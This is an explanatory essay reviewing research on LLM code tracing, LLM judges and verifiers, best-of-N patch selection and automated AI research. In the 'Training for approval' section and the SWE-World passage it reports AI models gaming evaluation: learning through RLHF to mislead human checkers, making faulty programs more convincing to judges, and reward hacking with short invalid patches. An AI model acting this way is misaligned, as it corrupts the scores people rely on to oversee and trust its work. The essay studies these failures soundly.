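An LLM that can't run a program may trace it in text, keeping track of each variable as it changes. One mistake can make the later steps wrong. If a model got each step right 99.9% of the time and its mistakes were independent, it would complete 5 steps without a mistake 99.5% of the time, but 1,000 steps only 37% of the time.

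An early test of this skill, CRUXEval (2024), has 800 Python functions of 3 to 13 lines. The model either predicts the output for a given input or finds an input that produces a given output. *Debugging code world models* (2026) reports a score of 85.0% on the output questions for a model whose training included records of running programs. Text outputs were 46% of the answers but 73% of the mistakes, so the model got about 24% of them wrong, compared with 8% of the others. In a pilot study for *Codoku* (2026), an LLM agent that could run code solved all 1,600 CRUXEval questions, but such an agent can do this without tracing the code itself.

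*Evaluating Exact Output and Checkpoint-State Prediction in Real Programs* (Chen, Bucur and colleagues, 2026) presents a harder test, with 400 cases, mostly from programming contests, and four questions per case. Two questions ask for the program's final output, one for an input that needs few steps and one for an input that needs many. The other two ask for the values of several variables partway through a loop and just after it. The models could not run code. The table shows the share of correct answers with each model's reasoning set to high or turned off (for GPT-5.6 Sol, "off" means minimal).

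| Model | Reasoning | Output, short run | Output, long run | Inside the loop | After the loop |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | High | 93.0% | 77.0% | 65.5% | 63.5% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | Off | 46.2% | 32.9% | 7.8% | 12.6% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | High | 91.5% | 71.0% | 52.8% | 39.8% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | Off | 19.2% | 14.5% | 0.2% | 0.5% |
| Qwen3.8-27B | High | 82.0% | 44.2% | 16.5% | 14.5% |
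| Qwen3.8-27B | Off | 12.2% | 13.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |

Even the best model got almost a quarter of the long runs wrong. On a routine from NetworkX, a library for analysing networks, it got only 6 of 120 answers right, and no other model got any right. However, this is only one routine, and answers had to match character for character.

These errors don't fit the simple picture of one slip per so many steps. In one case, the program reads a string of 0s and 1s and keeps a running total. The long input repeats "01" 501 times, so a full trace has 1,002 steps. But after n repetitions the total is n × (n + 1), and a model that notices this can find the answer with one multiplication:

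501 × 502 = 251,502.

Chen, Bucur and colleagues also checked whether longer runs led to more errors among questions of the same kind. Doubling the number of steps multiplied the odds of an error by 1.05 (95% confidence interval 0.99 to 1.11). If each step had a small, independent chance of error, doubling the steps would roughly double the odds. The models may be using shortcuts, or some short programs may be hard for other reasons. Long inputs can also involve larger numbers and longer answers, so the lower scores on long runs may not be due to the number of steps.

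Models make mistakes when they predict what programs do, and *SolidCoder* tests fairly directly whether those mistakes make them misjudge programs. In this system, GPT-4o writes a program and some tests, then runs them and repairs any failures. The full system solved 77.0% of 165 contest problems, compared with 69.1% when GPT-4o predicted what would happen instead of running the code. In the paper's illustrative example, a program should rotate the list [1, 2, 3] one place to the right to give [3, 1, 2]. The program returns [2, 3, 1], but the model traces through the code and concludes that it passes.

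The difference of 7.9 points is only 13 problems, so its exact size is uncertain. Another change had a larger effect. When GPT-4o no longer had to list difficult inputs before planning its program, the system solved only 53.3% of the problems. Judging a program is a different task from writing one, but it also requires thinking of the right input, since even a perfect trace of the tidy program on [2, -1, 3] would reveal nothing wrong.

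Better tracing doesn't automatically help with larger tasks either. Chen, Bucur and colleagues cite an experiment in which training a small model on records of running Python programs raised its CRUXEval score from 44.6% to 73.9%. After further training, its score for repairing real software on SWE-bench Verified was 18.4%, compared with 18.6% without the records.

### When polish stops being a clue

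A judge can form an opinion of a program without tracing it. Clear names and sensible structure often go with working code, so relying on them can be a reasonable shortcut. Suppose half of all programs look polished, and 80% of those work, compared with 40% of the untidy ones. A judge who accepts the polished programs and rejects the rest will be right 70% of the time.

Now suppose an LLM writes all the programs in a polished style, and 60% of them work, as before. The judge accepts every program, so it is right 60% of the time and catches none of the faulty ones. The shortcut fails because polish no longer distinguishes working programs from faulty ones.

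Edits to comments and names show that appearance can change a verdict. The reverse test breaks the program while barely changing how it looks. For example, changing `range(i, j + 1)` to `range(i, j)` in the clumsy program makes it leave out the last number of every run, so it returns 2 for [2, -1, 3] instead of 4.

Fedrushkov, He and colleagues (2026), in *Semantic vs. Structural Signals*, used small changes of this kind to compare two ways of scoring code. The first was an ordinary LLM judge. The second was the probability that an LLM assigns to the program's text, given the task. An LLM assigns a probability to each token (a word or part of a word) based on the text before it, so the score is a sum:

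log P(program | task) = sum of log P(token | task and earlier tokens).

The LLM judges, especially the larger ones, did well on LLM-written programs. But they failed to distinguish correct solutions from minimally altered versions of them. The probability score did worse on the LLM-written programs but consistently distinguished the correct solutions from the altered ones.

The formula suggests why. The two versions are identical up to the change, so that part of the sum cancels out. If the model gives the original token a probability of 90% and its replacement 2%, the scores differ at that point by

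ln 0.90 − ln 0.02 = 3.8,

and the identical text before it can't hide the difference. Two programs written separately differ in many places, and differences in names, layout and length can easily outweigh the one that matters.

We would expect this result from judges that respond to a program's general appearance, but also from judges that read carefully and trace the program's execution badly, because both would miss small changes. The success of the probability score is also hard to interpret. The test problems are public, so a model may have seen the original solutions in its training data. Such a model would assign a lower probability to any changed version, whether or not the change broke the program.

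A harmless change, such as swapping two independent statements, would help to check this. In the study by Crupi and colleagues, GPT-4-turbo often rejected code with such changes, but it also rejected most of the versions with inserted bugs, which doesn't fit well with the claim that judges can't detect small changes. It had already judged all the original functions correctly, so they may have been easier than usual. Surface features do influence judges, but these experiments don't show how many of the judges' everyday errors result from those features.

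### Blind spots that models share

The model that writes a program and the model that judges it have usually learned from much of the same public text. If code in that text often initializes `best` to 0, the first model may do the same and the second may not flag it.

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) shows how such agreement distorts scores when a judge's own answers serve as the answer key. If the judge gets a question wrong and another model gives the same wrong answer, the judge marks that answer correct. Judges therefore overrated models less accurate than themselves, especially models from the same company or family. They underrated more accurate models, whose correct answers they sometimes marked wrong.

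A panel of judges doesn't remove mistakes that its members share. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, found an average correlation of 0.21 between the errors of ten LLM judges. A standard formula converts this into an equivalent number of independent judges:

n / (1 + (n − 1) × r) = 10 / (1 + 9 × 0.21) ≈ 3.5,

where n is the number of judges and r is the average correlation. Adding more judges of the same kind soon stops helping, because the result can never exceed 1 / r, or about 4.8. In up to 28% of the team's comparisons between two systems, one seemed significantly better only because the analysis ignored the shared errors.

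For code, *More Convincing, Not More Correct* (2026) reports how often three judges accepted about 210 programs that had failed hidden tests. A small model had written the programs and was also one of the judges. No judge saw a reference solution.

| Judge | Faulty programs accepted | Correct programs accepted |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B (judging its own programs) | 44.5% | 88.1% |
| Gemma-3-12B | 60.0% | 86.9% |
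| Qwen3-8B | 25.7% | 94.9% |
| All three accept | 16.4% | not reported |

If the judges' errors were independent, all three would accept a faulty program only

0.445 × 0.600 × 0.257 = 6.9%

of the time. The real figure is more than twice as high, and its 95% confidence interval (12% to 22%) excludes 6.9%. Requiring all three to agree also has a cost. It must reject at least 13% of the correct programs, because Gemma alone rejects that many.

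This doesn't prove that similar training caused the shared errors. Some bugs are harder to see than others, so even judges with nothing in common would tend to miss the same ones. Two of the three judges also belong to the Qwen family. Whatever the cause, a unanimous verdict gives a user weaker evidence than it would if the judges' errors were independent.

### Do judges prefer their own programs?

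Several studies have found that LLM judges tend to choose their own answers. This can be legitimate, since a strong model often has the better answer. *Do LLM Evaluators Prefer Themselves for a Reason?* (Chen, Wei and colleagues, 2025) separated legitimate choices from biased ones using mathematics, factual questions and short Python tasks with checkable answers. It tested 11 judges, each comparing its own answers with those of seven other models.

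On the Python tasks, models that were better at writing programs were also more accurate judges, with a correlation of 0.90. But when a large model compared its own incorrect program with a correct one, it still chose its own about 50% to 75% of the time.

That could be a bias in favour of the model's own work. A simpler explanation is that a model that got a problem wrong may not understand it well enough to judge anyone's solution. Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?*, tested this by replacing the judge's wrong answer with another model's wrong answer to the same question. If the judge is equally likely to choose that one, its errors don't depend on who wrote the answer.

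The table shows four of the 11 judges on the Python tasks. The second column is the average probability that the judge gave to its own wrong program when the alternative was right. The third is that figure minus the probability for another model's wrong program.

| Judge | Probability for its own wrong program | Excess over another model's wrong program |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-72B | 25.8% | 10.3 points |
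| Llama 3.3 70B | 38.7% | 9.0 points |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 15.3% | 0.5 points |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 50.1% | −0.4 points |

The average probability for the 11 judges' own wrong programs was about 33%, of which only about 4 points were specific to their own work. This excess was statistically significant for seven judges, so self-preference exists, but it accounts for a small part of the errors. Across all the tasks they tested, including summaries and translations, Roytburg and colleagues attribute 89.6% of apparent self-preference to the judge's general uncertainty.

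Their control doesn't rule out shared errors. If two models make the same mistake, the judge will accept both programs for the same reason, and the subtraction will remove that effect too. Using a different model as the judge may therefore remove a judge's small preference for its own work but leave the larger problem of shared errors.

### Training for approval

A model can also learn to exploit an evaluator's errors. Developers often train LLMs on human ratings, a method called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). The training rewards approval, which depends on more than correctness:

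approval = c × a + (1 − c) × b,

where c is the share of programs that work, a is the share of working programs that the evaluator accepts, and b is the share of faulty programs that the evaluator accepts. Training can raise approval by raising any of the three.

Suppose that 40% of a model's programs work, and that the evaluator accepts 90% of the working programs and 40% of the faulty ones. The approval rate is then 60%. If the model learns to make its faulty programs more convincing, so that the evaluator accepts 60% of them, the approval rate rises to 72% even though still only 40% of the programs work. To reach 72% through better programming instead, the model would need 64% of its programs to work. Someone who sees only the approval rate can't tell which of these changes happened.

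Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) found this effect with human evaluators in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*. People with limited time checked a model's programs and its answers to reading comprehension questions. After the model was trained with RLHF, they accepted more of its wrong answers, although it had not become better at the tasks. This is direct evidence that training a model for approval can make people's judgements of its work less reliable, but it doesn't show that an LLM judge would make the same mistakes.

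*More Convincing, Not More Correct* examines the corresponding problem with LLM judges that have no reference answer. A model trained against such a judge can learn to win its approval without solving the task. The faulty programs in the table above date from before this training. All three judges accepted 16% of them, so a model trained against those judges would have had errors to exploit from the start.

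In extreme cases, an LLM judge's scores can have little to do with quality. Chen, Wei and colleagues cite research on "null" models, which give the same fixed reply to every question, and some of these replies won top scores from LLM judges. The models' designers wrote the replies to fool the judges, so the research shows that this weakness exists but not that ordinary training leads to it.

### Which errors does longer reasoning remove?

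Longer reasoning helps most with tracing. In tests by Chen, Bucur and colleagues, turning reasoning on raised the models' overall scores by 33 to 55 percentage points. This is expected when the answer is fixed and the model only has to work it out. GPT-5.6 Sol still made many errors with high reasoning, so a judge model's trace may still be wrong.

Surface features are harder to overcome. Moon and colleagues tested judges that reasoned step by step, and comments and names still swayed them, even when the judges wrote test cases first. Reasoning should help if the judge uses it to trace the code, but a model can also use it to justify a first impression.

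The evidence conflicts on whether reasoning first reduces a judge's preference for its own work. Chen, Wei and colleagues found that judges chose their own wrong answers less often when they reasoned first, and less often still when they were models trained to reason at length. Roytburg and colleagues found no consistent benefit after subtracting the judge's general uncertainty, and some Qwen models became more biased. They tested only ordinary models told to reason step by step. Both results could be right if reasoning makes a judge more accurate overall but doesn't reliably remove its small preference for its own work.

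Longer reasoning may do little to correct errors that judges share. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) compared LLM judges with a different type of model built for grading. The LLM judges repeated nearly all of one such model's confident errors, even at high reasoning effort. These judges graded work against rubrics, and an error meant a disagreement with human raters, so the result may not carry over to code. Some of the errors may also reflect unwritten conventions that the raters knew and the judges didn't, which no amount of reasoning would reveal.

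Running a program adds information that doesn't come from the judge's training, and it can help even when nobody knows the right output. *Incoherence as Oracle-less Measure of Error in LLM-Based Code Generation* describes a method that generates several programs for the same task and compares their outputs. If two programs give different outputs where only one output is correct, at least one of them is wrong. So if 30% of pairs disagree on an input, at least 15% of the programs are wrong on it. The method detected about two-thirds of incorrect programs, with no false alarms on the average task. But it can't detect a mistake that all the programs share. For example, if every program started `best` at 0, they would all agree on 0 for [-3, -1, -2].

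Longer reasoning about a research idea can make better use of what people already know, but it can't supply a measurement that nobody has made. Small experiments can provide new measurements, and even five-minute runs improved GPT-5's forecasts in tests by Foster and colleagues.

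## Is it better to choose among candidate programs by reading them or by running them?

In best-of-N selection, the verifier can read the candidate programs or run them. *R2E-Gym* (Jain, Singh and colleagues, 2025) found that the two methods worked about equally well in experiments on repairing real software, and that combining them worked much better than either alone. Later teams built verifiers that read programs and outperformed generated tests, but those comparisons were less evenly matched.

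How much a verifier can help depends on its error rates and on how many of the candidates work.

### When few candidates work

On C++ programs, the GPT-4o judge in Moon and colleagues' study accepted 89.5% of the correct programs and 41.6% of the wrong ones. The share of its accepted programs that are correct is

precision = p × a / (p × a + (1 − p) × f),

where p is the share of candidates that are correct, a is the share of correct programs that the judge accepts, and f is the share of wrong programs that it accepts. If half of the candidates are correct, 68% of the accepted programs are correct. If only a tenth are correct, the figure is

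0.1 × 0.895 / (0.1 × 0.895 + 0.9 × 0.416) = 19%.

The judge is no worse than before. It still accepts two-fifths of wrong programs, but wrong programs now outnumber correct ones by nine to one. To get back to 68%, it would have to accept only 4.6% of wrong programs.

Generating more candidates doesn't raise this limit. Iyengar (2026), in *Sample, Mix, or Verify?*, gives an exact formula for a user who takes a random candidate from those the judge accepts:

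chance of success = precision × (1 − (1 − s)^N),

where N is the number of candidates and s is the share of all candidates that the judge accepts, here 46%. The part in brackets is the chance that the judge accepts anything at all. With a tenth of the candidates correct, the formula gives these results:

| Candidates | At least one is correct | The chosen one is correct |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 9% |
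| 4 | 34% | 18% |
| 16 | 81% | 19% |

With a single candidate, the judge can only lower the success rate, because it sometimes rejects a correct program and leaves the user with nothing. Iyengar found the same effect with real patches. When the reading verifier from R2E-Gym had to accept or reject a single attempt, the success rate fell from 32.5% to 25.1%. However, this measure counts a rejected patch as a failure, and many users would rather have no patch than a broken one.

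### Taking the highest score

A verifier that gives graded scores doesn't have to accept or reject anything, since the user can take the candidate with the highest score. Suppose that scores and quality are both normally distributed and have a correlation of r. A candidate whose score is one standard deviation above average is then, on average, r standard deviations better than average. The highest of 16 scores is typically 1.77 standard deviations above average, so

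average gain in quality = 1.77 × r.

The program with the highest score out of 16 is expected to perform 0.53 standard deviations above average if the correlation r between score and performance is 0.3, and 1.41 above if r is 0.8. The highest of 64 scores is typically about 2.34 standard deviations above average, so at r = 0.3, generating four times as many candidates helps about as much as raising the correlation to 0.4.

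Both calculations assume that the candidates don't depend on the judge. Training a model on the judge's scores breaks this assumption because the model can learn to exploit the judge's errors. A correlation measured on earlier programs then no longer applies. Best-of-N selection also favours overrated programs. At r = 0.3, the winner's score is 1.77 standard deviations above average, but its quality is only 0.53 above. However, selection only chooses from programs the model would have written anyway, whereas training can make overrated programs more common.

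### Twenty-six attempts at each repair

Jain and colleagues trained a coding model with 32 billion parameters and tested it on the 500 issues in SWE-bench Verified. They collected 26 attempts at each issue and compared three ways of choosing among them.

The test-based verifier uses a second trained model, which explores the project and writes a script of ten tests for the bug. The verifier also runs the project's existing regression tests, which check that old features still work. It keeps only the patches that pass the most regression tests, then scores each one by how many of the generated tests it passes.

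The reading verifier is a smaller model that reads the full record of an attempt, including the coding model's stated thoughts, its commands, their output and the final patch. It turns its probabilities for "yes" and "no" into a score, as SWE-RM does.

The combined verifier keeps the patches with the highest reading scores, then adds each patch's reading score to the number of tests it passes. Because the reading score lies between 0 and 1, patches that pass more tests rank higher, and the reading score breaks ties.

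| Method | Issues solved |
|---|---|
| One attempt | 34.4% |
| Best of 26, reading | 42.8% |
| Best of 26, tests | 43.7% |
| Best of 26, combined | 51.0% |
| Best of 26, perfect choice | 64.4% |

Choosing programs by running tests solved only four or five more issues out of 500 than choosing by reading them, a difference that could easily be chance. Each method alone closed about 30% of the gap between making a single attempt and always choosing the best candidate, while combining them closed 55%.

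More than half of the improvement over reading alone came from regression tests that the projects already had. Reading combined with only these tests solved 47.4% of the issues, and the generated tests added another 3.6 percentage points.

### Why do generated tests fail to separate the candidates?

A verifier that counts passed tests can't choose between two patches that pass the same number. Jain and colleagues counted how many generated tests gave different results for the highest-ranked correct and incorrect patches. For most issues, fewer than 20% did, which is at most one test in a script of ten.

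Many of the other tests passed on the unrepaired code, so they hadn't reproduced the bug. Others failed even on the official fix, mainly because the tests contained errors.

Some tests passed incorrect patches and failed correct ones. For example, a test that expects 0 for [-3, -1, -2] would pass the tidy but incorrect program from the first section and fail the clumsy but correct one. Jain and colleagues call such tests toxic. They were rare overall, but for a few issues they made up as much as 10% of the tests. That is one test in a script of ten, enough to cancel out the script's one useful test.

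Writing more tests can help break ties. In one comparison with the combined verifier, raising the number of repair attempts from 16 to 21 increased the success rate from 47.6% to 48.4%. Running the test writer five more times instead raised it to 49.3%. The difference is fewer than five issues, but the test-writing runs usually took much less compute.

### Did the reading verifier believe what the coding model claimed?

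Jain and colleagues suspected that the reading verifier relied on the coding model's account of its work. To check, they trained a version that saw only the final patch, and it chose a working patch 37.6% of the time, down from 42.8%. They concluded that the verifier had been using cues outside the patch, such as the model's written reasoning, even though what the model writes about a patch doesn't affect whether it works.

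But the record also contains the output of commands that the coding model ran, including its own tests. The patch-only version lost this evidence too. Another version scored 41.4%. Its label in the results is unclear, but it was probably given everything except the thoughts. If so, removing the thoughts lowered the score by only 1.4 points, and removing the rest of the record lowered it by another 3.8. The verifier runs nothing, but it probably benefits from what the coding model ran.

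The team also examined one incorrect patch for SymPy, a mathematics library, that the verifier had accepted. They looked at attention weights, which are the weights a model gives to earlier text as it produces its answer. In the two passages with the highest weights, the coding model had written that its work was successful, for example that it had reproduced the issue and handled the edge cases. This suggests how a confident summary could mislead the verifier, but it is a single case, and high attention weights don't prove that those passages caused the answer.

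### Why combining them works

Two verifiers are more useful together if they make different mistakes. Suppose that each one's scores have a correlation of r with quality, and that the two sets of scores have a correlation of c with each other. The average of the two scores then has this correlation with quality:

r × √(2 / (1 + c)).

If r is 0.3 and the verifiers' errors are unrelated, c is 0.09, and averaging their scores raises the correlation from 0.3 to 0.41. The gain from choosing among 16 candidates then rises from 0.53 to 0.72 standard deviations. If the verifiers mostly make the same mistakes, so that c is 0.8, averaging raises the correlation to only 0.32.

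Tests and reading are likely to go wrong in different ways, since a confident summary can sway only the reading score and a crash in a badly written test can change only the test result. Jain and colleagues didn't report the correlation between their two verifiers, but the jump to 51.0% suggests that it was far from perfect.

### A reading verifier that beat generated tests

Shum and colleagues later reported much better results from reading alone. They collected 32 attempts at each issue from two coding models and compared their verifier, SWE-RM, with those from earlier systems, including Agentless and DeepSWE.

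| Method | Qwen3-Coder-Flash | Qwen3-Coder-Max |
|---|---|---|
| One attempt | 51.6% | 67.0% |
| Agentless, tests | 52.6% | 65.0% |
| DeepSWE, tests | 54.6% | 67.6% |
| DeepSWE, reading | 53.2% | 66.2% |
| SWE-RM, reading | 62.0% | 74.6% |

With the stronger coding model, none of the earlier verifiers did much better than a single attempt, and two of the three shown did slightly worse.

SWE-RM had two large advantages over the earlier reading verifiers. It learned from about 100,000 attempts, while R2E-Gym's verifier learned from 5,700. It could also read records of up to 256,000 tokens, much longer than the earlier verifiers could. When the team limited a verifier to 32,000 tokens, the limit for several earlier ones, it could score only 12.5% of the attempts, and the attempts it chose solved 67.4% of the issues. With the full length, that rose to 74.4%.

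The results therefore show that a well-trained reader can beat older test generators, but not that reading beats running in general. The comparison includes no test generator with similar training, and SWE-RM learned from test results.

### Equal at choosing, unequal for training

Shum and colleagues also used reading verifiers as the reward for training a coding model. Two early versions were almost equally good at choosing among candidate programs, raising the success rate by 4.7 and 4.5 points. Training went smoothly with one but became unstable and collapsed with the other.

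An invented example shows how this can happen. Two verifiers score the same four attempts at a task:

| Attempt | Correct? | Verifier A | Verifier B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Yes | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| 2 | Yes | 0.8 | 0.3 |
| 3 | No | 0.2 | 0.8 |
| 4 | No | 0.1 | 0.7 |

Both verifiers give attempt 1 the highest score, so they are equally good for best-of-N selection. But training uses all the scores. A common training method makes attempts with above-average scores more likely in future and the others less likely. Verifier B's average score is 0.675, so training with it would make the two wrong attempts more likely and the correct attempt 2 less likely.

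Shum and colleagues measure this kind of error with the AUC, the chance that a random correct attempt scores higher than a random incorrect one. In the example, the AUC is 100% for A and 50% for B. The AUCs of the team's two real verifiers differed by 9.5 percentage points. The verifiers also differed in calibration, which is how well scores match actual success rates. For example, about 90% of the attempts that a well-calibrated verifier scores at 0.9 are correct. The better verifier's calibration error was a third of the other's.

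It is hard to tell which difference caused the collapse. Adding 0.2 to every score would spoil a verifier's calibration but wouldn't change which attempts were above average. The team also calculated the AUC across all issues together, so a verifier can do well partly by recognising easy issues, which doesn't help it compare attempts at the same issue. For the R2E-Gym reading verifier, Iyengar found an AUC of 0.79 across all issues and 0.75 within individual issues.

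Using both methods gave the best results for training, as it did for choosing. In Shum and colleagues' combined reward, a finished attempt gets its reading score, plus 1 if it passes the tests. The resulting model solved 54.8% of the issues in a single attempt, compared with 51.8% for a model trained with tests alone. The difference is only 15 issues, but the combined reward also gave the best results on four other benchmarks, by 1.2 to 2.4 points. On those benchmarks, training with reading alone and training with tests alone gave similar results. Training with a poorly calibrated reader produced models that scored only about half to two-thirds as high.

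### What do reading and running cost?

Raghavendra and colleagues report the costs of several ways of choosing among 16 attempts at each issue. Claude Sonnet 4.5 wrote the rubrics, the tests and a set of reference patches. GPT-5 graded the attempts against the rubrics and compared them with the reference patches. It also judged attempts without rubrics or reference patches.

| Method | Qwen3-32B attempts | Qwen3-Coder attempts | Cost per issue |
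|---|---|---|---|
| Random choice | 22.6% | 39.6% | none |
| Generated tests | 33.6% | 49.0% | $0.515 |
| Similarity to a reference patch | 35.0% | 49.6% | $0.736 |
| Judging the patch directly | 37.1% | 50.2% | not reported |
| Rubric | 40.6% | 54.2% | $0.293 |
| Perfect choice | 51.4% | 65.6% | none |

Running the tests was not the expensive part. Claude's work on the tests cost $0.499 per issue, and running them cost only $0.001 per patch. The rubric cost $0.245 to write and $0.003 per patch to apply. At these prices, tests would become the cheaper method with more than 127 candidates per issue:

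(0.499 − 0.245) / (0.003 − 0.001) = 127.

These figures don't include building the software environments, which SWE-bench Verified supplies. For a project without a working environment, building one could be the largest cost of running tests.

The tests may also have been at a disadvantage. The description of this method mentions only newly generated tests, and adding existing regression tests improved the result of R2E-Gym's reading verifier by about 4.5 points. Raghavendra and colleagues also found that a simple combination of rubrics and generated tests chose better than either method alone.

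The quality of the rubrics depended heavily on the model that wrote them. Rubrics by the strongest models raised the success rate for Qwen3-Coder's attempts to about 54%, compared with about 45% when Qwen3-Coder wrote the rubrics itself. Choosing the patch most similar to the other 15, with no rubric, gave 47.6%. Much of the advantage therefore came from a stronger model's understanding of the project, and a user with access to that model could ask it to fix the issue directly.

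Rubrics can also penalise good patches. The official human fixes pass all the tests but averaged 0.82 out of 1 on Claude's rubrics. The rubrics were sometimes too specific about where to change the code. For patches that passed the tests but got low rubric scores, GPT-5 classified 54% of the rubric objections as useful, such as those pointing out a missed root cause, and the rest as redundant, too specific or otherwise mistaken.

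### Predicting the test results

An LLM can also read the tests and predict their results without running them. In *SWE-World*, Sun, Song and colleagues (2026) trained a model to write a test report for a patch and then decide whether the patch passes. Its decisions matched the real results 75.4% of the time, and a larger version reached 77.0%.

The team used the smaller model to choose among eight attempts at each issue, averaging three predictions for each attempt. This raised the success rate from 55.0% to 68.2%. The reading verifier from R2E-Gym reached 59.4% on the same task.

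This comparison is uneven because the predictor saw the benchmark's own tests and a correct fix for each issue, while the other verifier didn't. In everyday use, someone who already had a correct fix wouldn't need to choose among candidates. The method makes more sense for training on old software projects, where the correct fix is known but nobody can get the tests to run.

Predicting a program's output was a weaker substitute for running it while a coding model was still working. Sun and colleagues had a second model predict the output of the commands that the coding model, MiniMax-M2.1, used to test its changes. MiniMax-M2.1 solved 68.4% of the issues when it saw real output and 60.2% when it saw the best predictor's output, even though that predictor could see the correct fix.

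The predicted test results also led to reward hacking, which means raising a score without achieving what it was meant to measure. When the predictor decided without reasoning first, the coding model learned to submit short, invalid patches that the predictor accepted. Training was stable when the predictor reasoned first. Reasoning also raised the predictor's accuracy from 57.8% to 71.2% in a smaller comparison.

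### How strict should a verifier be?

The best threshold for accepting a patch depends on the number of attempts. For the R2E-Gym patches, Iyengar's method recommended using no verifier with one attempt, a lenient threshold with two and a stricter one with four or more. Rejecting a correct patch matters less when there are other attempts to choose from. With two or more attempts, choosing the highest-scoring patch worked better than any fixed threshold.

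A pass-or-fail verifier lets the user stop at the first candidate it accepts. Under Iyengar's formula, a random choice among several accepted candidates is no more likely to be correct than the first one. In simulations on contest problems, stopping early gave about the same success rate with 5% to 25% less computing.

A threshold can also become too lenient when the coding model improves. On a set of mathematics questions, a stronger model's wrong answers passed a fixed threshold more often than a weaker model's for 16 of 19 scoring models. After Iyengar adjusted the thresholds so that the same share of each model's correct answers passed, the stronger model's wrong answers passed more often for only nine. Fixed tests have no threshold to adjust, and on HumanEval the original tests accepted 1.5% of the wrong programs by Vicuna-7B, an early open model, and 31% of those by GPT-4o.

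Asking more judges helps only if it raises the acceptance of correct answers by a larger factor than the acceptance of wrong ones. Iyengar compared one judge's verdict with a majority vote over nine verdicts, on mathematics and science questions rather than programs. On the mathematics questions, the vote raised the acceptance of wrong answers from 50.7% to 53.4% and of correct answers from 93.1% to 95.5%, and it made almost no difference to the final choice. A third of the wrong answers were accepted by at least six of the eight judges. On the science questions, the vote reduced the acceptance of wrong answers by a quarter and raised the success rate by 4.8 points with 64 candidates.

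## What changes when research ideas are run automatically?

In the Stanford execution study, people spent an average of 103 hours on each idea. At that pace, nobody can test hundreds of ideas or use the results to teach a model which ones work. Si, Hashimoto and Yang returned to the problem in January 2026 with three more colleagues. In *Towards Execution-Grounded Automated AI Research*, they had LLMs propose the ideas, write the code and learn from the scores.

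### From a paragraph of text to a score

The system that carries out the ideas consists of an implementer, a scheduler and a worker. The implementer gives an LLM the idea and a working baseline program, and prompts it for ten versions of the code change at once. If a version doesn't fit the existing files, the LLM receives the error message and can revise the version up to twice. The implementer keeps the first version that fits, though that version may not do what the idea describes. The scheduler regularly checks for new programs, determines what hardware each one needs and queues it. The worker runs the experiment and uploads the results.

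The team built two tasks. In the post-training task, the baseline program uses GRPO, a common reinforcement learning method, to train a small model to solve math problems. Every idea gets the same training time, and its score is the highest accuracy the model reaches on validation questions.

The pre-training task comes from the nanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model from scratch to a loss of 3.28 in the shortest time. To keep the runs equally long, the team gave each idea 25 minutes and scored it by 1 / loss. In both tasks, an idea could be anything from a changed number to a new training algorithm. The team locked the evaluation code because, early in development, some ideas had let the trained model see the words it was supposed to predict.

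Whether an idea gives a valid result depends heavily on the model that carries it out. When Claude Sonnet 4.5 carried out 50 of its own ideas for each task, 84% of the post-training ideas and 90% of the pre-training ideas gave a valid result. When GPT-5 carried out Claude's ideas, those rates fell to 42% and 78%.

Most failures were ideas that needed complicated changes or software the system didn't have. One would have mixed information from the previous two or three tokens into each position before the model's attention layers. The team notes that this idea closely resembles a recently published method. The executor couldn't get it to run, so the system never tested whether it worked.

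### Searching with feedback

The search works in rounds:

1. The ideator proposes a first batch of 50 ideas for post-training or 80 for pre-training, and the executor runs them all.
2. For part of the next batch, the ideator sees earlier ideas that beat the baseline and proposes variants that combine their strengths.
3. For the rest of the batch, it sees a random selection of earlier ideas and proposes something completely different.
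4. The executor runs the new batch, and the search returns to step 2.

At first, each model used half of each new batch to improve on past successes and half to explore new ideas. The exploratory share shrank in later rounds. After ten rounds, each model had proposed 500 ideas for post-training and 800 for pre-training. The table compares the best of them with the baselines and the best human entries.

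| | Post-training accuracy | Pre-training time |
|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 48.0% | 35.9 minutes |
| Best idea from the search | 69.4% | 19.7 minutes |
| Best human entry | 68.8% | 2.1 minutes |

The human entry for post-training came from a Stanford graduate class that was assigned the same task. The search beat the best student by 0.6 percentage points, which is too little to count as a win. The accuracies reported for single ideas are all multiples of 0.2 points, which suggests a set of 500 questions, so the lead would be three questions. The search's score was also the highest of hundreds of noisy scores, so some of that lead may be luck. But the gain of 21.4 points over the baseline is far too large to be luck.

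In pre-training, the search cut the baseline's time by 45%, but the best human entry was still more than nine times faster than the search's result. The human entry built on work from a contest that had been running since 2024, while the search had only ten rounds.

To check whether the feedback helps, the team compared three rounds of search with best-of-N selection, using GPT-5 on the pre-training task and giving both methods the same number of ideas. The two methods performed about equally in the first round, and search was clearly ahead in the later rounds.

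With plain sampling, the best idea found improves slowly because the average idea stays the same. If idea quality is normally distributed, the best of 80 ideas is typically 2.4 standard deviations above average, and the best of 240 only 2.8. A search can raise the average by starting from ideas that worked. However, only Claude Opus 4.5 kept finding better ideas throughout the search, while Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5 levelled off early.

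### New methods or better settings?

The team used an LLM to sort the ideas into those that only changed the baseline's existing settings and those that needed new code. The table shows accuracy for post-training (baseline 48.0%) and loss for pre-training (baseline 3.255), where lower is better.

| Task | Model | Share that only changed settings | Best of these | Best with new code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
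| Post-training | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 41.1% | 69.4% | 67.4% |
| Post-training | Claude Opus 4.5 | 3.7% | 50.4% | 61.6% |
| Post-training | GPT-5 | 5.0% | 50.2% | 60.0% |
| Pre-training | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 31.3% | 3.208 | 3.208 |
| Pre-training | Claude Opus 4.5 | 8.7% | 3.147 | 3.141 |
| Pre-training | GPT-5 | 15.4% | 3.195 | 3.170 |

The best post-training result, a gain of 21.4 points, came entirely from changing settings in the existing code. Claude Sonnet 4.5 found that a simpler training method, already an option in the baseline program, worked better than GRPO on this task, and then tuned the numerical settings.

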